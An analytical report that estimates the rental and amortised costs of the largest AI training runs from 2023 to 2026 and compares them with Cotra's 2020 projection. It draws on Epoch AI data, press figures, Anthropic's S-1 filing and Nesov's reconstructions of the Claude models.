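| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 24 million | FLOP at 35% utilisation | $48 million |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 200 million | press report | $400 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 185 million | cluster size and duration | $370 million |
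| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 246 million | scaled up from Grok 3 | $490 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 51 million | FLOP at 35% utilisation | $100 million |

The cost estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are too close to rank. Grok 4 has the highest public cost estimate of any 2025 model, but Google's largest models of that year have no public estimate. Grok 4's amortised cost is about 12 times GPT-4's $40 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's data, puts the increase at roughly tenfold after inflation. In rental terms the increase is smaller, at about six times GPT-4's $78 million and less than three times Gemini Ultra's $191 million.

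Until GPT-4.5, the cost of the most expensive run was usually a guide to what the best models cost, but by 2025 it had become less reliable. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4, even as the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's list of large models, Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Cotra projected the cost of the most expensive run, so her projection for 2025 should be compared with the cost of Grok 4, not GPT-5.

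In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the fall in OpenAI's training computation to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of a run's computation would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would raise the cost of the whole run almost in proportion.

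## 2026: frontier models whose training costs are mostly undisclosed

OpenAI's training computation rose again in 2026, if a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for its model GPT-6 Astra is right. That is about twice the computation used for Grok 4, and renting H100s to do it would have cost about $1.5 billion. By contrast, Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each. The New York Times and Anthropic figures measure computation, not spending, so the dollar costs for 2026 are even less certain than those for Grok 4.

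### GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 figure appears in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian edition of a New York Times article on how much arithmetic AI takes. Bhatia gives 1.8 × 10^19 operations for GPT-1, 2.6 × 10^24 for GPT-3.5, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra, which is more than 50 million times the GPT-1 figure. Fifty million times 1.8 × 10^19 is 9 × 10^26, so Bhatia's GPT-6 figure lies between 9 × 10^26 and 10^27.

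The GPT-4 number is almost the same as the one in the 2023 leak, so the series probably draws on outside estimates. The GPT-6 figure is more likely to be another of these than a disclosure by OpenAI. Within a week, Parekh (2026) repeated the GPT-6 figure as "nearly an octillion" calculations in *AI*, a newsletter post, but this repetition adds no support to it.

At 35% utilisation, 10^27 FLOP takes about 800 million H100-hours, or $1.6 billion at $2 an hour. The lower value of 9 × 10^26 FLOP gives $1.4 billion. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), notes in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders usually estimate the largest runs last three to four months. To finish in that time, OpenAI would have needed the equivalent of 280,000 to 370,000 H100s. xAI already had 200,000 GPUs in one cluster in 2025, so the figure is physically plausible.

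Several things could move the cost a long way from $1.5 billion:

- Training in 8-bit numbers would halve it, to about $750 million.
- If a fifth of the FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, it would rise to about $2.4 billion.
- At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour, the run would cost $1.9 billion.
- Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar than H100s, which would bring the cost down again.

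The total may also cover more than one training run. Bhatia gives the computation for training GPT-6 Astra "in total", and developers sometimes continue training an existing model instead of starting a new one. If part of GPT-6 Astra's pretraining came from an earlier release, the 10^27 FLOP would include that earlier training, and the largest single run would have cost less.

### Grok 4 kept its place in Epoch AI's data

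In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The New York Times didn't publish its GPT-6 figure until October, so the two don't contradict each other. A run of nearly 10^27 FLOP would be about twice as large as Grok 4's.

Epoch AI's September statement also offers a little evidence about Google's Gemini 4 and xAI's Grok 5. If Epoch AI's analysts had a confident estimate above 5 × 10^26 FLOP for any Gemini or Grok model, they would presumably have named that model instead. But the statement covers only known models, and a company that discloses as little as Google did about Gemini Ultra could hold the record for a long time without being listed. The ranking therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what either company spent.

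### Falling loss doesn't reveal the FLOP

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI and written by its chief scientist, gives figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. With a fixed method, the loss falls predictably as training computation grows. Inferring the computation from the loss therefore requires assuming that the method hasn't changed.

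The published losses fell sharply in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Cotra, who wrote the 2020 projection, now works at METR.

Bigger runs are unlikely to explain all of this, as a rough calculation shows. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' data, gives losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-4o was among the many models that used no more than three times GPT-4's computation, GPT-4.5 probably used at least six times as much as GPT-4o. On that estimate, six times the computation lowered the loss by 0.028. At that rate, the further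 drop of 0.115 to GPT-6.2 Astra would take more than ten doublings of computation, or a run of over 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Renting H100s for that run would cost more than $600 billion.

GPT-4.5 is an imperfect baseline, because a better-executed run might have lowered the loss further. Even so, better methods or data must account for much of the drop in loss. OpenAI measures the loss on code from its own codebase, so training on more code could lower it without any extra compute.

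In gw's reading, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem around March 2026, applying two years of research and several larger runs in quick succession. This account is sensible and allows for both research and scale as causes, but it gives no sizes for the runs. Epoch AI's first estimate for GPT-4.5 showed how inaccurate it can be to infer FLOP from performance. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 could have come from a run smaller than GPT-6 Astra's or one several times larger.

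### Anthropic's upper bound

Anthropic's disclosure came in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, an article on how to pace AI development. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, took under 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, made the same statement on X. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post from the next day, reports that McCandlish said the count includes post-training, and so reinforcement learning, which makes the bound much more informative than one that covers only pretraining.

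Under the usual assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, or between $95 million and $340 million across the plausible range of utilisation and price. The upper part of that range is more likely than usual because the bound includes post-training. If half of the FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run would take about 180 million GPU-hours and cost $360 million at $2 an hour. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore cost less than about $350 million each to train, and many probably cost less than $100 million.

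These sums are small relative to Anthropic's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in under five days.

This doesn't explain what the rest of the hardware was used for. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and 凤凰网's summary lists experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning among the uses that still need a lot of it. It is unclear whether Anthropic counts generating synthetic data as part of a model's training.

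Anthropic had a reason to publicise a low number. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose extra safety obligations on developers at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026 the company has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25, and leading models that fall below the current one support that argument. The threshold probably also explains why the company gave a bound at 10^26 and no actual totals. The statement is still the best evidence available on the 2026 Claude models, because Kaplan and McCandlish, unlike outside estimators, know the real figures, and colleagues could easily contradict such a specific claim if it were false.

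### How much room "most" leaves

The disclosure doesn't name the models, and the most expensive ones could all be exceptions. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, and 凤凰网 lists four that went through post-training at the same time, from smallest to largest: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The word "most" in the disclosure would still be correct if every Haiku, Sonnet and Opus model of the year stayed under 10^26 FLOP and every Fable model exceeded it.

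The phrase about advancing the frontier narrows this only slightly. It implies that at least one model under the bound set a new standard when it came out, but that could have been an Opus model from early in the year.

The number of model names is also a poor guide to the number of training runs. Kaplan's loss figures are 0.250 for both Mythos Preview (April) and Fable 5 (June), and 0.248 for Fable 5.1. The simplest explanation is that all three come from one pretraining run with different post-training. Anthropic may have done the same before, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279. Several of the year's exceptions could therefore come from a single very large run, paid for once.

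Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different data. Comparing Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 therefore doesn't show which training run was larger.

### Nesov's reconstruction of the Claude models

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the sizes of AI models, published estimates for Anthropic's models before the disclosure and revised them the day after it, in a reply to backslashN. The revision shows which of his assumptions changed.

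Nesov's original estimate for Opus 4, from which Anthropic developed versions up to 4.8, combined two assumptions, the first being that the model has about 650 billion active parameters. He checked this against the model's price and Anthropic's reported profit margin, which together indicate the cost of producing a token. That cost rises with the number of active parameters and falls as the chips run closer to capacity. A model of this size fits the prices if the chips run at 60% to 70% of capacity.

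The second assumption was about data. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time, Nesov took 120 tokens per active parameter as the most economical amount of training. That comes to 78 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 650 × 10^9 × 78 × 10^12 = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Nesov assumed that Anthropic did this work in 8-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, it would take 50,000 H100s about 100 days and cost $240 million at $2 per H100 per hour.

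After the disclosure, Nesov concluded that some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, must have used less than 10^26 FLOP. He therefore had to cut his estimate of the training computation to about a quarter of the original. Halving the model's size could do this, because computation grows with the square of size when data grows in proportion to size. But a model half as large would be cheaper to run, so the chips would have to work at only about 30% of capacity when serving customers to match Anthropic's prices and margins.

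Nesov found it more likely that several assumptions had each been somewhat wrong. The revised version has 450 billion active parameters, 60 tokens for each of them, and chips that serve customers at about 40% of capacity:

6 × 450 × 10^9 × 27 × 10^12 = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The new version also assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which takes twice as long as 8-bit arithmetic on an H100, so a fourfold cut in FLOP only halves the cost. The run would have used 25,000 H100s for about 100 days and cost about $117 million.

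This revision is reasonable, but Nesov chose the new values to bring the answer below Anthropic's bound, so the result can't confirm that bound. Other combinations of values would fit equally well, including an even smaller model trained on more data.

Nesov supposes, without asserting it, that Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That figure fits the rest of his reasoning. Anthropic charges twice as much per token for Mythos 5, which is closely related to Fable 5.0, as for Opus 4.6. If price is proportional to size, Mythos 5 has about twice as many active parameters and needed about four times the computation. Four times the revised Opus figure is 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Before the disclosure, Nesov had used the same logic to guess about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5.

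The weak point in this argument is inferring size from price. A company can charge more for its best model simply because customers will pay more, so Mythos 5 could be much less than twice as large and might itself be under 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule this out. Nesov takes the Mythos and Fable models to be the exceptions implied by "most", but the word allows other readings.

At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit numbers costs about $480 million, nearly the same as the estimate for Grok 4. The full range of utilisation and price gives $280 million to $1 billion. Later Fable models may have cost more in total. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further pretraining, which would add to the $480 million.

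Nesov thinks that training a model as good as Fable 5.0 would now cost less, about $160 million for 10^26 FLOP. He thinks that new pretraining methods became available in 2026, after Anthropic had pretrained Fable 5.0, and that they make each FLOP about three times as effective. He sees signs of these methods in Opus 5.5, whose loss of 0.243 was lower than that of the larger Fable 5.1.

### The run Anthropic postponed

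凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment research and on protecting its models' parameters from theft. This moves the start to January 2027, so the run is not among those completed by the end of 2026.

Nesov expects it to be the first Anthropic model larger than Fable, at probably about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. He had previously expected 6 × 10^27 for a frontier model of 2027. The new figure is again a quarter of the old one, so the estimates for all three models come from applying the same correction:

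| Model | Nesov's earlier estimate | Cost | Revised estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $240 million | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $117 million |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5.0 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | $1.0 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $480 million |
| Run planned for January 2027 | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | $4.8 billion | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | $2.4 billion |

The costs assume H100s at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, with 8-bit arithmetic for the earlier estimates and 16-bit arithmetic for the revised ones. The disclosure directly supports only the top row. If Nesov was wrong about Opus for a reason specific to that model, such as unusually little training data, the estimates for the larger models don't need a correction of the same size.

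The H100 conversion is also least reliable for the 2027 run, which will probably use newer chips. On Rubin, a recent generation from NVIDIA, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, but only twice as fast on an H100. A 16-bit run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would therefore take as long on a Rubin cluster as an 8-bit run of 6.6 × 10^27. If Anthropic used those chips, Nesov's revision would hardly lower the cost. A developer with Rubin chips would also have a strong reason to use 8-bit numbers, so the switch to 16-bit is the most doubtful part of the 2027 estimate.

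### Where the multi-billion-dollar figures come from

The $2.4 billion in the table is the estimated cost of a training run that hasn't started, calculated from one commentator's guess at its size. Other figures in the billions are for a data centre or a whole company rather than a single run.

New Carlisle is an example of the first kind. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion, far more than any one run would use up. A 100-day run on the entire site would take 1.7 billion GPU-hours. The run would cost $3.4 billion at $2 per GPU-hour, or about $3 billion if measured by depreciation, assuming the whole site lost value as fast as its chips. At 35% utilisation, it would reach about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. A run costing several billion dollars was physically possible in 2026, but a company would have had to give up using its largest site for customers and experiments for more than three months.

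The largest figure in circulation is a company-wide computing bill of $750 billion, which Parekh says is in Anthropic's draft S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. At $2 an hour, that would rent 43 million H100s for a year, so it can't be the cost of one training run or even a year of training runs.

Amodei's remark of July 2024 did concern training runs, but it put them at around $1 billion, not several.

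Extrapolating from past growth also gives a cost of several billion dollars. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Continuing from Grok 4 at that rate gives about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, which would cost $8 billion on rented H100s. GPT-6 Astra's reported total is a fifth of that. Unless a much larger run remains secret, growth in the largest runs has slowed since Grok 4.

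### The costliest run completed by December 2026

The low estimate for the most expensive training run so far is $490 million, the estimated cost of Grok 4, which xAI finished in 2025. If no later run cost more, Grok 4 is still the most expensive. Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0 is too close to Grok 4's to tell which model cost more.

Any estimate above that level depends mainly on GPT-6 Astra. If the New York Times figure is right and describes a single run, the rental cost was about $1.5 billion if OpenAI trained with 16-bit numbers, or $750 million with 8-bit ones. OpenAI hasn't said which it used. The geometric mean of the two is about $1.1 billion. Substantial reinforcement learning at low utilisation could raise the cost to $2.4 billion.

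Outside estimates can also be much too high, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. If the GPT-6 figure were four times too high, as Nesov's estimate for Opus appears to have been, the run would have cost about $380 million and Grok 4 would keep the record. Estimates can be too low as well; Epoch AI raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 sixfold.

Cotra's projection also covers training runs for unreleased models. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had an unreleased model that was better than anything they sold. Anthropic's had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's model came from a new run of about Fable's size that used better methods. OpenAI's could be larger than GPT-6 Astra, and so could a Google model that never entered Epoch AI's ranking.

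A reasonable range for the rental cost of the most expensive run completed by December 2026 is therefore $500 million to $2.4 billion, with a best guess of about $1.1 billion. The range is a judgement, and the best guess depends heavily on a single newspaper figure. Without that figure, the best-supported estimate would be Grok 4's $490 million.

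## Why company budgets grew faster than single runs

Dario Amodei expected the cost of training runs to rise much faster than it did. On Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in April 2024, he said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that the cost would move towards $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. No model released over the following year has a best cost estimate above about $500 million. The best guess for the most expensive run completed by December 2026 is about $1.1 billion, and the top of the estimated range, $2.4 billion, is less than half of the $5 billion he gave as his lower figure.

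Companies' total spending on computing came much closer to Amodei's numbers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Anthropic's total computing bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Amodei's forecast was far better than it looks if he was also counting experiments and failed runs, but he was talking about models in training, which most naturally means the runs themselves.

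By the end of 2025 he was publicly worried about overspending. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes him complaining in December that some AI companies were "YOLO-ing", and saying in February 2026 that Anthropic spent somewhat less than some of its competitors.

### OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024

The estimate for OpenAI starts from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training that year and $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users). They also listed $1 billion for research computing, amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, and so estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5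 billion.

The analysts then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. They chose this window because a model usually comes out some months after its training. These runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion, and GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that. For the other models, the analysts set a range of FLOP and converted it to dollars. The ranges are wide, such as 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^26 for the video model Sora Turbo.

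The share stays low when the inputs change. At the top of their ranges, the models other than GPT-4.5 would together have used about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $365 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Adding $750 million for GPT-4.5, a high estimate, brings the total to $1.1 billion, or 22% of the research and development budget. The accounting assumption matters less. The share would be 8% if OpenAI was spreading its research computing costs over three years instead of two, and 12% if it wasn't spreading them at all.

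The budget is less certain than an audited account because the documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI checked it against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. A company with that much revenue and large losses could plausibly have spent about $6 billion on computing.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu used these accounts to repeat the comparison:

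| Company | Spending period | R&D computing | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

Z.ai's and MiniMax's budgets, unlike OpenAI's, come from official filings, but the cost of their final runs depends on guesses about utilisation and price. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of these inputs. They applied each combination to all of a company's models, because they regarded utilisation and price as conditions of the market or the period, so the errors don't average out across models. With the ranges they chose, utilisation and price alone make the final runs' share of each budget uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, or roughly 6% to 25% for Z.ai and 11%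 to 46% for MiniMax.

MiniMax's range should be even wider, because nearly half of its final-run spending is for one video model, Hailuo 02, whose computation Denain and Wu had to guess. Without that model, the final-run share of the budget falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the budget still includes research spending on Hailuo.

The budget figures for Z.ai and MiniMax may be too low. Z.ai's figure covers only the fees it paid to outside computing providers, not the hardware it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million that Denain and Wu give for four quarters. If the three-quarter figure is right, MiniMax's share is also too high.

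Denain and Wu asked whether companies behind the frontier spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. In theory they should, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. The comparison can't settle the question with only three companies and errors this large, but it does make it unlikely that OpenAI's low share was peculiar to one company or one year.

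### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. It gives much better evidence on spending than the press reports about OpenAI. The figures below combine the filing's numbers, as several outlets report them, with Epoch AI's total for 2023:

| Period | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | $433 million | $41 million |
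| First quarter of 2025 | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

Spending in the latest quarter is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 total. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The rental cost of the largest single run has slightly more than doubled each year since GPT-4, whether the comparison ends with Grok 4 or with the best guess for 2026. If a budget quadruples each year while the cost of the largest run doubles, the run's share of the budget halves each year.

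Anthropic owns very little hardware, so its bill is close to a rental cost and can be compared directly with the rental estimates for single runs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was surprised that the company had spent only $482 million on capital investment in the first half of the year. At the usual 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the third-quarter bill would pay for about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

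Part of the latest increase reflects higher prices. The amended filing shows that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing under short-term commitments. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that this computing cost significantly more than similar capacity under the company's long-term contracts. Kim had argued that Anthropic would probably pay more for computing because it had underestimated demand, and these purchases suggest that it did. The amount of computing must therefore have risen by less than the bill, which grew by 76% in one quarter.

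Anthropic could afford this largely because of its revenue. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter.

The much larger totals in the press are promises to pay over many years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts the company's commitments at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The $750 billion from the draft filing was also a total of multi-year commitments.

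### Research and serving customers

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that its computing bill grew mainly because of research and development, rather than because more people were using Claude. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in those six months. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of this went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives the cost of producing what the company sold as $2.4 billion, or 27% of the bill. Most of the remaining $6.5 billion or so went to research and development.

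Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research and development "computing and infrastructure". This can't all be for computing, because it is more than the company's whole computing bill. It is probably the company's total research and development expense, including staff.

The same accounts allow a rough comparison with a year earlier:

1. The cost of serving customers rose by 135% to $2.4 billion, so it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025.
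2. Anthropic spent $0.9 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2025. Parekh gives growth of 300% to the second quarter of 2026, which implies $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025. The half-year total was therefore about $2.3 billion.
3. Serving customers took about 44% of that total, leaving $1.3 billion.

In one year, spending on computing for purposes other than serving customers grew about fivefold, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion, while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. The exact shares are uncertain because the cost of serving customers can include items other than computing, and companies differ in where they record the cost of free users. But these problems would have to be very large to change which grew faster.

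OpenAI, by contrast, shifted its computing budget toward inference. Research and development took about three-quarters of the budget in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split at roughly half research and half inference. Serving OpenAI's users, who number around a billion, plausibly accounts for much of the growth in its budget.

OpenAI's computing budget for 2025 was probably about $17 billion, since Epoch AI describes the $50 billion planned for 2026 as roughly triple the previous year's budget. According to leaked accounts reported by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's total costs for 2025 were $34 billion, with close to half paid to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing. The similarity between the two figures may be partly coincidence, because OpenAI also rented computing from other companies and may have paid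 Microsoft for other things.

Half of OpenAI's $17 billion in spending would be $8.5 billion for research and development. GPT-5's final run, at $100 million to $230 million, would be 1% to 3% of that. If OpenAI again splits its spending evenly, GPT-6 Astra, at a best guess of about $1.1 billion, would be about 4% of the 2026 research budget.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Training GPT-4.5 took an estimated 185 million GPU-hours, which would have occupied all of the 2024 hardware for 20 days. GPT-5 took an estimated 51 million, which would have occupied all of the 2025 hardware for about 30 hours.

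### xAI and the SpaceX filing

xAI's spending is harder to measure because it built its own data centres instead of renting. It is now part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract under which Anthropic rents computing from xAI for a reported $1.25 billion a month, according to Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*. This is income for SpaceX, and it doesn't show what xAI spends on training. It does show how much the capacity is worth. A single month's payment is about two and a half times the estimated rental cost of Grok 4.

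The payments have since grown. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements that will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all of the capacity. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, one from January 2027 and the other from March.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour would cost $10.8 billion, or 22 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. This somewhat overstates the gap, because xAI had fewer chips when it trained Grok 4. But xAI was willing to rent out large amounts of capacity in 2026, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to have kept its training runs small.

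### Where the rest of the research money goes

Denain and Wu list four main uses besides final runs: experiments at various sizes, tests of ideas before a company commits to a large run, synthetic data, and models it never releases. No company has published how much it spends on each.

Experiments can cost more than the run they prepare for. A test at 1% of the size of a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $1.6 million, so 300 of them cost three times as much as the run. Companies at the frontier have more directions to explore and nobody to copy, and newer kinds of post-training have further increased the number of experiments.

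Abandoned large runs also count as research. OpenAI's Orion runs reportedly cost half a billion dollars each. One failed run of that size would use a tenth of the 2024 research and development budget, as much as all of that year's successful final runs combined.

Some of the money pays for idle chips. Chips sit idle more during experiments, which involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, than during final runs, when engineers work hard to keep the hardware busy. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending. If final runs achieve 35% utilisation and everything else 15%, then final runs that take 10% of the spending perform about 21% of the FLOP.

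The length of a run also limits how much of a year's budget it can use. The largest runs probably last only three to four months, whereas a company pays for its chips all year. A four-month run on a fifth of a company's chips uses less than 7% of the annual budget. To use a third, the run would need every chip the company has for four months, and the company would have to stop its research and its service to customers.

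### What a frontier model costs

These budgets suggest that producing a frontier model costs far more than its final training run. Based on the shares in the table, total computing spending was about 4 times the cost of the final run for MiniMax, 8 times for Z.ai and 10 times for OpenAI. At those multiples, Grok 4's $490 million final run would imply between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion of computing. Staff would add to that, though by a smaller proportion than in 2023. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, including pay in shares, which was about a sixth of its spending on computing.

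A multiple of 10 is probably too high for a single model. Much of a company's research serves several models, and some serves models that come out a year or more later. This delay lowers the multiple substantially when budgets grow quickly. Suppose that research comes a year before the final run it supports, and that research spending triples each year. The research behind OpenAI's 2024 runs would then have cost about $1.5 billion instead of $4.5 billion, and the total would be 4 times the cost of the final runs instead of 10.

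The multiple also depends on which company is training the model. Denain and Wu point out that a company that already knows what works could reproduce a frontier model for much less than the original developer spent. The cost of the final run is a better guide to what that company would spend than the original developer's research budget.

The cost of a single run is still the number to compare with Cotra's projection, because her model estimates when a developer could afford one sufficiently large run. Five billion dollars spread over thousands of experiments doesn't produce a model trained with five billion dollars of computation. The experiments produce better methods, which reduce the FLOP needed for a given result, and Cotra's model has a separate input for that reduction. Adding research spending to the cost of the run would therefore count the same progress twice.

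Cotra expected the ratio of a whole project's cost to the cost of its run to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive. The multiples of 4 to 10 are within that range, even though they exclude staff costs. But she expected the fall because developers would economise on everything except the run, and there is little sign of that. OpenAI had by far the most expensive runs of the three companies and the highest multiple, and its 2025 budget implies an even higher one.

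The budgets support Cotra's argument that large technology companies could afford a $1 billion training run by 2025. Such a run, about $1.2 billion at 2024 prices, would have taken roughly 15% of what OpenAI probably spent on computing for research and development in 2025. OpenAI had the money and chips for it but apparently expected to gain more from experiments and from further training of smaller models.

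## Recorded costs against the projected path, year by year

In every year from 2023 to 2026, the costliest known training run cost less than the 2020 path projected. The best estimates are between 40% and 61% of the projected amounts:

| Year | Costliest known run | Amortised cost | Rental cost | Range of rental cost | Rental cost in 2020 dollars | 2020 path | Ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
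| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | $30 million | $191 million | $64 million to $574 million | $163 million | $280 million | 58% (19% to 174%) |
| 2024 | GPT-4.5 | none published | $390 million | $205 million to $750 million | $320 million | $530 million | 60% (32% to 117%) |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | $490 million | $370 million to $800 million | $395 million | $1 billion | 40% (30% to 65%) |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | none published | $1.1 billion | $500 million to $2.4 billion | $860 million | $1.41 billion | 61% (28% to 133%) |

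The table lists each run under the year its developer probably finished it, because Cotra, as quoted by Hadshar, forecast when runs would be completed, not when they would be published. The projected path's values are for the end of each year. Consumer prices were about 18% above their 2020 level in 2023, 21% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. The 2026 row assumes another 3% of inflation.

The ranges reflect different kinds of uncertainty, so they can't be combined into a probability that the projected path was too high. Gemini Ultra's range allows for a factor-of-three error in the chip-hours, and GPT-4.5's is an 80% interval. Grok 4's covers hourly prices of $1.50 to $3 and the possibility that the run took 400 million GPU-hours. The 2026 range is a judgement that also allows for doubt about which run cost the most. The last three rows share an assumed price of about $2 per GPU-hour, so an error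 in that price would move all three in the same direction.

### Grok 4 was about a year late

The 2025 comparison is the most informative because Cotra gave an explicit best guess for that year. Training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $395 million in 2020 dollars, which is roughly 40% of the projected $1 billion.

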